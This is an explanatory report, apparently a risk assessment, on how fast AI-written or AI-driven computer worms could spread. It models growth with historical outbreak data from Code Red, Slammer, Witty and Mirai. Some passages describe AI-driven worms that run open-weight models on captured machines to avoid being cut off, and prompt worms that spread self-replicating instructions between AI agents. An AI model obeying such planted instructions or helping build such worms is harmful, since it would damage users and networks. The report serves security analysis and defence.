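# How fast AI-written computer worms could spread, judged by past outbreaks

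## What a worm is and what AI could change

A computer worm is malicious software (malware) that copies itself from one machine to another without a person opening or running anything. Once the attacker gets it onto a first machine, each infected machine tries to infect others, so the copies can multiply with no further work from the attacker, who usually has little further control over them. Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most costly cyberattacks ever, according to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. AI models can now find flaws in real software and write code that exploits them. Much of the available evidence on how quickly a worm written or steered by an AI could do damage comes from older outbreaks, several of which researchers measured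 while they were under way.

The classic definitions come from Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*. A worm is an independent program that passes on a complete working version of itself, while a virus is code that adds itself to other programs and stays inert until one of them runs. The word "worm" comes from the network "tapeworms" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, and researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory borrowed it for experimental programs that did useful work as they moved between machines. Usage has always varied, and Halstead and Righetti, for instance, also count programs that travel by email and need the recipient to open an attachment. The narrower sense, which excludes such programs, is better for questions of speed, because a program that needs a click can spread no faster than people read their mail.

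A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate jobs that take different skills. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, but only on machines whose owners install it. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, and so has not patched, is called a "zero-day". The payload is whatever the malware does to a machine besides spreading, such as encrypting its files for ransom. Some worms have no payload. Others leave behind a botnet, a network of infected computers that the attacker controls remotely and can use to send spam or flood a website with traffic.

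### The Morris worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, then a research network of roughly 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit judgment that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor network security was, and he intended the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. It had four ways into a machine. It exploited flaws in two common network programs, one that handled mail and one that answered requests for information about users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let users of one computer into another without a password.

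The Morris worm carried no payload. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, took the program apart at MIT and found that it did not destroy data or leave behind code that would run later. The harm came from a miscalculation. Multiple copies would slow a computer and reveal the worm, so the program checked whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and copies piled up until machines stalled or crashed.

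The one-in-seven rule was only part of the cause. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors in the check, which often left copies running when they should have shut down, more so on machines that were already overloaded. They regard reinfection as the worm's undoing because the extra load made people notice it.

People worked fast once they had noticed the worm. The first reports came at about 9 pm on the Wednesday. A group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the spread by 5 am on Thursday, and it posted patches for the flaws that evening. Most sites were clean by Friday evening. But the fixes had to travel over the same network as the worm. An anonymous warning with brief instructions for stopping the program went out at 3:34 on Thursday morning, and took well over 24 hours to get through, according to Spafford's chronology. Many sites had shut off their mail to protect themselves,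 which also cut them off from the fixes.

The widely repeated figure for this outbreak, 6,000 infected machines out of 60,000, has very little evidence behind it. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that nobody had made an official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traces the number to press accounts, which reportedly took MIT's estimate that 10 percent of its own machines were infected and applied it to the whole network. Other sites had different mixes of machines, so their infection rates may have differed. A Harvard researcher who queried users over the internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected.

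Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, recalls an even weaker basis for the figure. He writes that he was there when someone guessed the size of the internet and then guessed that the worm might have infected a tenth of it. People removed the worm by rebooting, which erased its traces, so the infected computers can't be recounted. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, gives "at least one computer in 20", which would be 3,000 or more. The estimates range from 1,000 to 6,000 computers, or from under 2 to 10 percent of the network.

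The 60,000 figure is also a poor denominator, because it includes a great many machines that the worm could never have infected. The worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with versions of Berkeley Unix. Logs at the University of Pennsylvania showed 210 attempts over twelve hours, all against machines that were not susceptible. The worm may have infected far more than 10 percent of the computers it could run on, but there is no way to tell. Even a correct final total would not give a rate of growth, which requires counts at successive times, so the Morris worm is more useful for learning the vocabulary than for measuring speed.

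### From individual hackers to states

For some years afterwards one person could still set off a large outbreak. Halstead and Righetti review 17 major worms from a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer, 13 of them from 1999 to 2004. They attribute eight of those 13 to hobbyists or lone professionals (five of the eight with a question mark) and one to an organised group, and leave four open. Of the later worms, Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008 came from organised groups, WannaCry from North Korea and NotPetya from Russia. The dataset includes a worm only if a public source claims it cost more than $800 million, and Halstead and Righetti distrust those claims. They still accept the downward trend in major worms because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time, and they point out that email filtering and regular patching made worms harder to launch in the same years. Filtering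 probably explains a good part of the decline, since nine of the 13 early worms spread by email alone. The decline is therefore weaker evidence about worms that need no click, because only four of the early worms were of that kind.

### Three things called AI worms

People use "AI worm" for three kinds of program that have little in common when it comes to speed.

An AI-written worm is one whose code an AI model produced before release, with no model involved once the worm is spreading. Halstead and Righetti study only this kind, which cannot rework its own code after release, and they consider AI help in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Such a worm spreads as fast as an ordinary worm, because its speed depends on its code, the network and the number of vulnerable machines, not on who or what wrote it. AI could change how many people are able to make a worm, and how soon after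 a flaw becomes known they could make it. This would lead to more frequent outbreaks, and perhaps less warning before each, before it led to faster ones.

An AI-driven worm uses a model while it spreads to decide how to attack each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines. It runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the machines it has captured, so no AI company can cut it off. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, and patching those few flaws stops it. Guan and colleagues' worm works out an approach for each target from what it finds there, and tries something else when an attempt fails. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the work, said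 that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas this one "can learn".

Relying on a model slows each new infection. A prepared exploit works or fails at once, while a model has to examine the target, propose a step, read the result and often start again. Hardware may also slow the spread, because only captured machines with a suitable graphics processor can run the model, and copies on weaker devices have to send their queries to those machines.

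A prompt worm is text containing instructions that lead an AI agent (a system that reads messages, handles files or takes other actions for a user) to pass the same text on to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to two earlier demonstrations: Morris II, in which self-replicating prompts spread through generative AI applications, and Prompt Infection, in which instructions passed directly from one model to another. A prompt worm exploits models' tendency to follow instructions that arrive inside ordinary content, so it doesn't need a flaw in the operating system.

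A prompt worm's speed depends on how busy the agents are. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a design in which an infected agent sends the worm's text onward when it next writes a reply, handles a user's request or takes a visible action in a shared channel, so the worm doesn't spread if nobody is using the agents. A prompt worm is arguably closer to a virus by Spafford's definitions, since its text does nothing until a host reads it. The email worms of the early 2000s, which sat in inboxes until someone opened them, are probably a better precedent than the worms that needed no click.

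So the historical record applies almost directly to AI-written worms, but less so to the other two kinds. For AI-driven worms, it still shows what happens as an outbreak runs out of vulnerable machines or meets a defence, but the rate at which each copy infects others has to be measured in new experiments. Prompt worms spread among agents that exchange messages, and old counts of unpatched computers don't show how many such agents exist.

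### A chain of five links

Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk with a short formula. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class $i$ they multiply the probability that it is capable of launching a data-damaging worm within a year by the probability that at least one of its members would be willing to, which gives $p_i$. The chance of at least one attack, and the expected damage from the first, are then

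$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i), \qquad \text{expected damage} = P \times \text{damages}.$$

In their illustration, a 20 percent chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion gives an expected damage of $2 billion for the year. The product assumes that the classes are independent, which is doubtful. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and by the end of June two attackers of different classes had used them, in WannaCry and NotPetya. If the classes' chances of attacking rise and fall together like this, then for given values of $p_i$ the formula overstates the probability of at least one attack and understates the probability of several in the same year.

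For the question of speed the formula is too compact, because everything that happens after release sits inside the single term "damages". It helps to open that term up. A worm does serious and lasting harm only if five conditions hold together, and past records can test each of them:

1. The attacker has a usable exploit. The strongest sort, which Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, needs no action by the user, runs the attacker's code from a distance with at least an administrator's privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. They consider the difficulty of developing one the main technical obstacle to a damaging worm. The history of known exploits, and of who developed them, is the evidence here.
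2. The growth rate is high. This is the number of new infections per infected machine per unit of time at the start of an outbreak, usually written $K$; the number of infected machines then doubles every $\ln 2 / K$. Researchers can estimate it from network telescopes, blocks of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic reveals infected machines.
3. The reachable population is large. What counts is the number of machines that have the flaw and that the worm can get to, written $N$, which may be a small part of all the machines in existence. Counts of infected addresses from past outbreaks put a floor under it.
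4. The defence comes too late. Patches, filters and disconnection all work if they arrive early enough, and how early that is depends on the growth rate. Dated accounts of past responses can be set beside the growth curves.
5. The damage lasts. A worm that only clogs networks leaves much less behind than one that wipes or encrypts data. Loss estimates exist for many outbreaks, of very mixed quality.

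The Morris worm had the exploits it needed and reached most of the major American research centres overnight, although nobody can put a value on $K$. It could infect only two makes of computer. Patches came about a day after the first reports, too late to prevent the outbreak but soon enough to end it by the weekend. The worm did no lasting damage because Morris chose not to program it to do any. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files on the machines it infected.

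## Rate of spread: the growth curve and measured doubling times

The Morris worm's growth rate is unknown because nobody counted infections as it spread. When the Code Red worm broke out on 19 July 2001, several groups were routinely recording stray internet traffic. Stuart Staniford, president of the security firm Silicon Defense, fitted a curve to some of this data that same night. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, warned readers of a security mailing list that this was "late night, hasty math", but it held up well. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, published a fuller version of the model, and most later work on worms that pick their targets at random starts from it.

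### The logistic model

Let $a$ be the share of the $N$ vulnerable machines that the worm has infected by time $t$, so that $Na$ machines are busy infecting others. At the very start, each of them finds and infects $K$ others per hour. Later on, some of the vulnerable machines it finds already carry the worm. If it picks addresses at random, only a share $1-a$ of its finds are new, and its rate drops to $K(1-a)$. In a short time $dt$ the outbreak therefore gains

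$$N\,da = (Na)\cdot K(1-a)\cdot dt,$$

and dividing both sides by $N\,dt$ gives the logistic equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,(1-a).$$

The factor $a$ speeds up the spread because each infected machine can infect others, and the factor $1-a$ slows it as fewer uninfected machines remain. While $a$ is tiny, $1-a$ is close to 1, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every $\ln 2/K$ (about $0.69/K$). New infections per hour peak at $KN/4$, when the worm has infected half the population. After that, a growing share of each copy's attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and $a$ slowly approaches 1. The infected share follows an S-shaped curve over time. The same equation describes an infectious disease in a closed population where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else.

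The solution is easiest to read as odds, meaning the ratio of infected to uninfected machines:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = e^{K(t-T)},$$

where $T$ is the moment at which the worm has half the machines. The odds grow at the constant rate $K$ from beginning to end, so a single number fixes the shape of the whole curve. One infected machine out of $N$ means odds of $1/(N-1)$, and half means odds of 1, so the time from one machine to half the population is

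$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(N-1)}{K}.$$

Because of the logarithm, an outbreak stays small for most of its duration. With 100,000 vulnerable machines, a worm takes $11.5/K$ to get from one machine to half of them and only another $2.2/K$ to reach 90 percent. About half of that total time is spent reaching the first 1 percent.

A worm that guesses addresses at random usually takes less time to infect half of a larger vulnerable population, although the formula seems to imply the opposite, because $K$ rises with $N$. The older internet addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and the chance that a random guess finds a vulnerable machine is $N$ divided by that number. Patching half the vulnerable machines therefore halves $K$ as well, and nearly doubles the time the worm takes to infect half of those that remain.

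Staniford and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. It holds $N$ fixed, which assumes that nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak. It also assumes that every infected machine has the same $K$ regardless of its processor or connection, chooses targets completely at random, and stays infected. The model ignores spread inside private networks behind firewalls. All of these assumptions are false to some degree, and one of them failed within three minutes for Slammer.

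$K$ describes only the start of an outbreak, not what a typical infected machine does over its whole course. In *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, Wang, Chen and Chen (2010) worked out who infects whom in an outbreak of this kind. On average, half of the infected machines never infect another, and over 98 percent infect no more than five, even if all copies of the worm work at the same speed. Machines infected late find few targets left. Over a whole outbreak, the average is just under one new infection per machine, since every machine except the first is infected by exactly one other.

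### Counting infected machines from unused addresses

Most measurements of $K$ come from network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so any traffic that arrives there is a mistake, an attack or a side effect of one. The largest telescopes cover 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses, so they receive about one in 256 of the probes from a worm that picks addresses at random. Their operators can multiply that count by 256 to estimate the total.

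How soon a network telescope detects an infected machine depends on the telescope's size. If the machine tries $r$ addresses per second and the telescope covers a share $p$ of them, the first probe arrives after $1/(rp)$ seconds on average. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculated this delay in *Network Telescopes* for a machine that tries ten addresses per second, about the pace of Code Red. The largest telescopes would detect the machine after 26 seconds on average, and within 1.3 minutes in 95 percent of cases. The average would be 19 days for a telescope with 256 addresses and 1.8 hours for one with 65,536, which is still too long to follow an outbreak that doubles in under half an hour.

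An analyst can then count either the probes or the distinct addresses they come from. Staniford and colleagues fitted their curve to the probes. The number of probes per hour is proportional to the number of machines infected at that time, whereas the count of addresses lags behind the outbreak because each newly infected machine takes a while to hit the telescope.

Address counts can misstate the number of infected machines, which is a worse problem than lag. Internet providers often give a customer a new address at each connection, so one infected machine can appear as several. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports about two million addresses spreading that worm between 2 and 16 August 2001, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. It concludes that addresses are not an accurate measure over periods longer than a day. Counts can also be too low, because all the machines in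 an office or home may share one public address. Nobody has a reliable correction for either error.

Network telescopes can also miss traffic, and they tend to do so when a worm is most active. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) reconstructed what individual machines had sent during the 2004 Witty outbreak and compared it with what two large telescopes had recorded. The telescopes had missed packets because their incoming links were full, so the raw data systematically understated how fast the infected machines were scanning.

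Some worms barely register on network telescopes. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent only one probe in eight to a random address and the rest to addresses near its own. Moore, Shannon and Brown saw no change in traffic when it began to spread. A worm that travels by email sends no random probes, and a machine that tries only ten addresses has less than a 4 percent chance of appearing on even the largest telescopes. The good measurements are therefore of worms that sent many probes to random addresses. A prompt worm, or an AI-driven worm spreading through one organisation's network, would probably not appear on a telescope.

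### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software through a flaw that the security company eEye had published on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft had patched eight days later. The first version appeared on about 12 July and spread very little. Because of a programming error, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies only tried addresses that earlier copies had already tried, and growth was linear.

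The version that broke out on 19 July did not have this error. Staniford inferred from the growth curve alone that someone had released a corrected version that morning, because the older one could not have produced such a steep rise. Analysts later confirmed this by disassembling the code.

Moore and colleagues noticed the change on their telescope at about 10:00 UTC. Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 and peaked at more than 2,000 newly infected machines per minute. It is unknown how long the peak lasted, because at 16:30 a filter installed on a campus router to relieve congestion from the worm cut off their main source of data, and they had to fall back on sampled records. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC. By then they had counted 359,000 infected addresses in just under 14 hours.

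Staniford fitted hourly probe counts from the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio and got a $K$ of 1.8 per hour. Moore and colleagues fitted their own data with 1.6 per hour and put the halfway point at 16:00 UTC. With $N$ at 359,000, $\ln(N-1)$ is 12.8, so going from one infected machine to half of them takes 7.1 hours at the higher rate and 8.0 at the lower. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, do nearly the same calculation and also get about 7 hours.

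The telescope data suggest about six hours, from 10:00 to 16:00. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the worm could have been spreading undetected before 10:00. Tracing the curve backwards at 1.6 per hour gives about 24 infected machines at that time. So few would have been hard to spot any earlier, since between 100 and 600 unrelated machines probed the same telescope in any two-hour period. The worm could have been spreading since about 08:00, or the attacker could have started it on several machines.

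Code Red came back on 1 August, kept alive by machines whose clocks were wrong, and its return was a harder test of the model. In *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, Staniford (2001) reported that he estimated the new growth rate, about 0.7 per hour, before there was any sign of saturation, and used it to predict roughly when the outbreak would level off. The logistic curve seems to have worked for forecasting an outbreak already under way.

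It was less accurate as a way to count vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues concluded from the fall in $K$ from 1.8 to 0.7 that fewer than 40 percent of July's vulnerable machines were left, which follows if $K$ is proportional to $N$. Moore, Shannon and Brown had more direct evidence. They probed a random sample of July's victims every day and found that only about a third had been patched when the worm returned. On 1 August they counted 275,000 infected addresses, 77 percent of the July figure. The growth rate therefore fell by more than the population did, perhaps partly because some internet providers had begun to block the worm's traffic.

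Another part may come from assuming a fixed $N$, because the number of active infected machines rose sharply at about 8 am local time and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspect many were office desktops whose owners didn't know they were running a web server and switched the machines off when they went home.

### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates a $K$ of 7 per minute, give or take 1, and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The worm reached its full scanning rate of 55 million probes per second across the internet after about three minutes. It infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within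 ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

Slammer's $K$ of 7 per minute is 420 per hour, roughly 250 times Code Red's. Both worms guessed addresses at random, but a copy of Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, which usually never came. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so its speed was limited only by the capacity of the infected machine's internet link. In the early minutes, the average copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses per second, compared with about 11 for Code Red.

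Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives a growth rate $K$ of $\ln 2/8.5$ per second, or 4.9 per minute. On a logistic curve that starts from one infected machine, half of the $N$ vulnerable machines are infected after a time of $\ln(N-1)/K$. For 75,000 machines, $\ln(N-1)$ is 11.2, so Slammer should have infected half of them after about 2.3 minutes and 90 percent less than half a minute later.

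Probe counts from DShield, a project that pools intrusion logs, followed the logistic curve closely at first, then levelled off abruptly while the curve was still climbing steeply. By then the worm had filled the links it was travelling over. According to the same team's journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), new copies had to compete with existing ones for bandwidth and so added less and less to the total, and some networks shut down under the load.

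Congestion sharply reduced the total probe rate. At the published average of 4,000 probes per second each, 75,000 infected machines would have sent 300 million per second, but the actual peak was 55 million, less than a fifth of that. The model's $K$ therefore fell as the number of infected machines rose, instead of staying constant. This slowed growth in addition to the usual slowing from the $1-a$ factor.

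The figure of 90 percent in ten minutes is less certain than the early growth rate. The Slammer team could not tell when a given machine was infected. Their monitors covered only about one address in 16,000, and a flaw in the worm's random number generator meant that many copies never tried a monitored address. The best record of the early spread, from the University of Wisconsin, ends after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The ten-minute figure appears to rest on the total scanning rate. At 55 million probes per second, the worm would have covered more than 90 percent of the internet in a little over ten minutes. The count of 75,000 comes from the 74,856 addresses that the monitors recorded in the first half hour, and is a minimum.

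For the same reason, working backwards from the ten minutes gives the wrong growth rate. Shakkottai and Srikant describe an example worm with a $K$ of 1.5 per minute and 85,000 vulnerable machines, which would take about 8 minutes to spread widely, and call its performance comparable to Slammer's. The total times are similar, but Slammer's measured early rate was several times higher before congestion slowed it. A response planned around the slower curve would assume minutes of warning that defenders did not have with Slammer. The first filters went up long after the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines.

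### Why the published doubling times disagree

Both Slammer papers give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, which corresponds to a $K$ of 1.12 per hour. At that rate, Code Red would have taken 11.4 hours to reach half of its 359,000 machines, compared with 7.1 hours at the 1.8 per hour that Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver also co-wrote the Slammer papers, so a real difference of opinion is unlikely.

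The most likely explanation is an error in converting $K$ to a doubling time. Both published doubling times match $1/K$, but the doubling time in this model is $\ln 2/K$, which is about 31 percent shorter. Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted a rate of 1.6 per hour to Code Red, so $1/K$ is 37.5 minutes. The rate for Slammer was 7 per minute, so $1/K$ is 8.6 seconds.

Early on, an infected machine takes an average time of $1/K$ to infect one other. The total grows by a factor of 2.7 in that time, rather than 2, because the new machines start infecting others at once. It's easy to overlook this and mistake $1/K$ for the doubling time.

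The Code Red data are good enough to check this. A population that doubles every 37 minutes grows at most 3.1-fold in an hour. In the hourly counts that Staniford posted, the background before the outbreak was about 13,000 probes per hour. With that subtracted, the worm's probes rose 4.4-fold, from about 23,000 in one hour to about 103,000 in the next, and growth was already slowing. The peak rate of infection also suggests a doubling time shorter than 37 minutes. In the model, this rate is $KN/4$, which is about 1,700 machines per minute for a 37-minute doubling time and about 2,400 for a $K$ of 1.6 per hour. Moore, Shannon and Brown measured more than 2,000. Code Red's doubling time was therefore about 23 to 26 minutes, and 7 to 8 hours is a better estimate than 11 for the time it took to infect half the vulnerable machines.

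The same correction gives Slammer a doubling time of about 6 seconds, with half of 75,000 machines infected after 1.6 minutes instead of 2.3. The evidence is weaker here. *Inside the Slammer Worm* fits the DShield counts with a curve whose $K$ is 6.7 per minute, which supports the shorter time. But if each infected machine guessed 4,000 addresses per second, and 75,000 of the 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, it would hit only 4.2 vulnerable machines per minute. A rate of 7 would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is possible because 75,000 is a minimum. This kind of estimate is crude in any case, since it gives about twice the measured rate for Code Red.

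The error amounts to about four hours for Code Red, which is enough time for people to respond, but about 40 seconds for Slammer.

### Measured rates side by side

Two later outbreaks also have usable measurements. The Witty worm attacked a family of firewall products in March 2004. CAIDA (2004), the internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, that runs one of the largest network telescopes, tracked it from the first packet. Mirai built a botnet from devices such as cameras and home routers in 2016, and Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports its early doubling time. Where a source gives $K$, the doubling time in the table is $\ln 2/K$.

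| Outbreak | Growth rate $K$ | Doubling time | Machines reached | Time to peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.6–1.8 per hour | 23–26 minutes (published: 37) | 359,000 addresses | Near saturation in under 14 hours | Moore and colleagues; Staniford and colleagues |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes | 275,000 addresses in a day | New infections peaked after about 14 hours | Moore and colleagues; Staniford |
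| Slammer, January 2003 | 6–8 per minute | 5–7 seconds (published: 8.5) | At least 75,000 | Scanning peaked after 3 minutes; over 90% infected within 10 | Moore and colleagues |
| Witty, March 2004 | Not given | Not given | About 12,000 | About 45 minutes | CAIDA |
| Mirai, 2016 | Not given | 76 minutes | Over 600,000 | About three months | Cloudflare |

The formula for the time to infect half the vulnerable machines does not apply to Witty, because Witty did not start from one machine. CAIDA's telescope registered 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far more than a single copy could have infected by then. Kumar and colleagues report that it spread to 12,000 machines in 75 minutes, but 75 minutes is also the length of the recordings they used, so CAIDA's figure of 45 minutes is better for the time to peak.

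An outbreak's early doubling time is a poor guide to when it will peak if the vulnerable population changes along the way. If Mirai had kept doubling every 76 minutes until it began to run out of vulnerable devices, it would have infected half of its 600,000 devices in about a day. Instead, it began on 1 August and did not peak until November.

Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, has no usable growth rate. Staniford and colleagues saw its connection attempts at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rise from almost none to nearly 100 per second within half an hour, but they measured this at only one site. Nimda also spread by at least five routes, including email and infected web pages, so no single growth rate $K$ describes it.

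These outbreaks are the direct precedents for an AI-written worm. Their doubling times run from about 6 seconds to over an hour, a more than 700-fold range. Slammer and Code Red spread at different speeds because they contacted their targets differently, and Code Red's rate more than halved between July and August even though its code was the same. Past worms therefore don't provide a single speed for comparison. Slammer is the right case for asking whether people could respond in time. Code Red is a better guide to worms that must wait for an answer from each machine they try.

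### The forecasts of 2002

Five months before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues forecast two classes of worm faster than any then known. A "Warhol worm" would infect most or all of its targets in a few minutes to perhaps an hour, and a "flash worm" would do so in tens of seconds.

The Warhol forecast came true almost immediately. Slammer spread to most of its targets in about ten minutes, and Witty, a year later, took about 45. None of the outbreaks in the table came close to the flash forecast. Even at its initial growth rate, Slammer would have needed two to three minutes to reach 90 percent of its targets, and it slowed before then because its own traffic congested the network.

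## Saturation: how many machines an outbreak can reach

The growth rate $K$ determines how soon an outbreak peaks, and the vulnerable population $N$ limits how many machines it can infect. A faster worm doesn't necessarily infect more machines. Slammer's $K$ was roughly 250 times Code Red's, but Slammer infected perhaps a fifth as many machines. For worms that guess addresses, $K$ rises with $N$, but other differences between worms affect $K$ far more.

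### What determines the vulnerable population

$N$ starts from the number of machines that run the flawed software. It then shrinks because only some versions or settings have the flaw, some owners have installed the patch, and some machines are out of the worm's reach:

$$N = M \times v \times u \times r.$$

Here $M$ is the number of machines with the software, $v$ is the share of those machines with a vulnerable version or setting, $u$ is the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched when the worm comes out, and $r$ is the share of unpatched vulnerable machines that the worm can contact.

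Blaster, which appeared in August 2003, had about the largest $M$ possible for a worm at the time. According to Errata Security (2013), the blog of a security consultancy, it was the first worm to threaten all Windows desktops in their default configuration, of which there were more than 100 million.

Patching lowers $u$ slowly. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008 for the flaw that Conficker used, 29 days before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009, according to *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history the Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. Many of the unpatched machines ran counterfeit copies of Windows, whose owners were much less likely to install updates.

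Conficker nevertheless infected only a small part of that 30 percent. The highest published estimate of its size is 15 million computers, which is 30 percent of 50 million, and the world had many times more Windows computers than that. Some of the machines that escaped ran versions of Windows that were harder to attack, since Microsoft's warning singled out three older versions that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Many others must have been behind firewalls that blocked the worm. So these two factors, $v$ and $r$, probably protected more machines than patching did.

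A worm's own bugs can also lower $r$. An error in Conficker's random number generator limited its random guesses to a quarter of all internet addresses. Kumar and colleagues calculated that a milder fault of the same kind kept Witty from ever contacting about 10 percent of addresses.

### Witty ran out of targets within an hour

Witty attacked a component shared by several firewall products from Internet Security Systems. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that about 12,000 computers were vulnerable. A random guess at an address would find one about once in 360,000 tries, compared with about once in 57,000 for Slammer. The number of active machines still stopped rising after only 45 minutes, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Witty spread that quickly partly because it started on about a hundred machines at once.

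The owners of these machines were more careful than most, since all of them ran firewall software, but the worm got in through that software. The patch had come out only the day before, so $u$ was probably close to 1. Shannon and Moore conclude that an attacker can exploit a flaw in any "minimally deployed" software on a large scale. Witty's speed supports their conclusion, and the outbreak shows that rare software doesn't protect its users. But the software's rarity did limit the outbreak to about a sixth of Slammer's size.

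After that the outbreak shrank. Half of the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours. Filtering and clean-up contributed, but Shannon and Moore think the main reason was that Witty overwrote random parts of the disk, which crashed the machines it was spreading from.

Shannon and Moore regard the figure of 12,000 as a maximum. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the security firm F-Secure, thought it too low because the worm had wrecked many machines before anyone could detect them, and others sat behind additional firewalls that blocked their outgoing traffic.

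The first reason is weak. A copy of Witty sent 20,000 packets before it first wrote to the disk, and a telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses should have received about 78 of them. The telescope would almost certainly have detected even a machine that crashed on that first write. The second reason holds, since no telescope can detect traffic that never leaves a company's network. Mikko mentions unconfirmed reports of fairly large outbreaks inside companies. The 12,000 figure is best read as an estimate of the machines whose traffic reached the open internet.

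The count of 12,000 infected machines is also slightly too low as a value of $N$, because Witty could not generate some addresses. If those machines were 90 percent of the vulnerable ones, there were about 13,300 in all.

### Mirai levelled off, then found new devices

Mirai spread mostly by logging in to cameras, video recorders and routers, without exploiting a software flaw. It used a list of 62 common usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings that nobody had changed. The number of machines it could infect, $N$, therefore depended on what manufacturers had shipped. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traced many of the identifiable devices to a few makers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 percent of the infections, possibly because the vulnerable brands sold well there.

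Antonakakis and colleagues report 11,000 infected devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours, so the number doubled fewer than three times in nearly 20 hours. The published doubling time of about 75 minutes can therefore describe only a short part of the first day. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the worm was held back by the devices' weak hardware and slow connections, by unreliable password guessing, or by a bottleneck in the attacker's servers. Infected devices only found new victims, and a separate program run by the attacker then installed the malware on those victims.

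During September 2016 the botnet settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. The worm did not survive a restart, so devices kept dropping out and others, or the same ones again, kept coming in. The logistic equation can allow for this with one more term. If infected machines lose the worm at a rate $c$, the infected share $a$ follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,(1-a) - c\,a,$$

and it stops growing when the two terms on the right are equal, at

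$$a = 1 - \frac{c}{K}.$$

The outbreak then never reaches the whole vulnerable population, and it dies out if machines lose the worm faster than it can spread ($c$ greater than $K$). A doubling time of 75 minutes means a $K$ of 0.55 per hour. If every device restarted once a day on average, $c$ would be 0.04 per hour and the outbreak would level off at about 92 percent of $N$. But since growth slowed so early, the effective $K$ was probably much lower, and Mirai's $N$ may have been well above 300,000.

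On 26 November 2016 a variant of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. Within days the number of infected devices jumped to about 600,000, and many of the new infections were in European networks that had previously had few. By 10 December infections in those networks had fallen, probably because internet providers such as Deutsche Telekom patched their customers' routers. About 100,000 infected devices remained at the end of February 2017.

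Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that this attack took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The whole botnet was smaller than that even at its peak, so at least a third of those customers' routers can't have been part of it at the time. An outbreak can disrupt more machines than it infects, and news reports often give the number disrupted.

### Conficker spread inside networks

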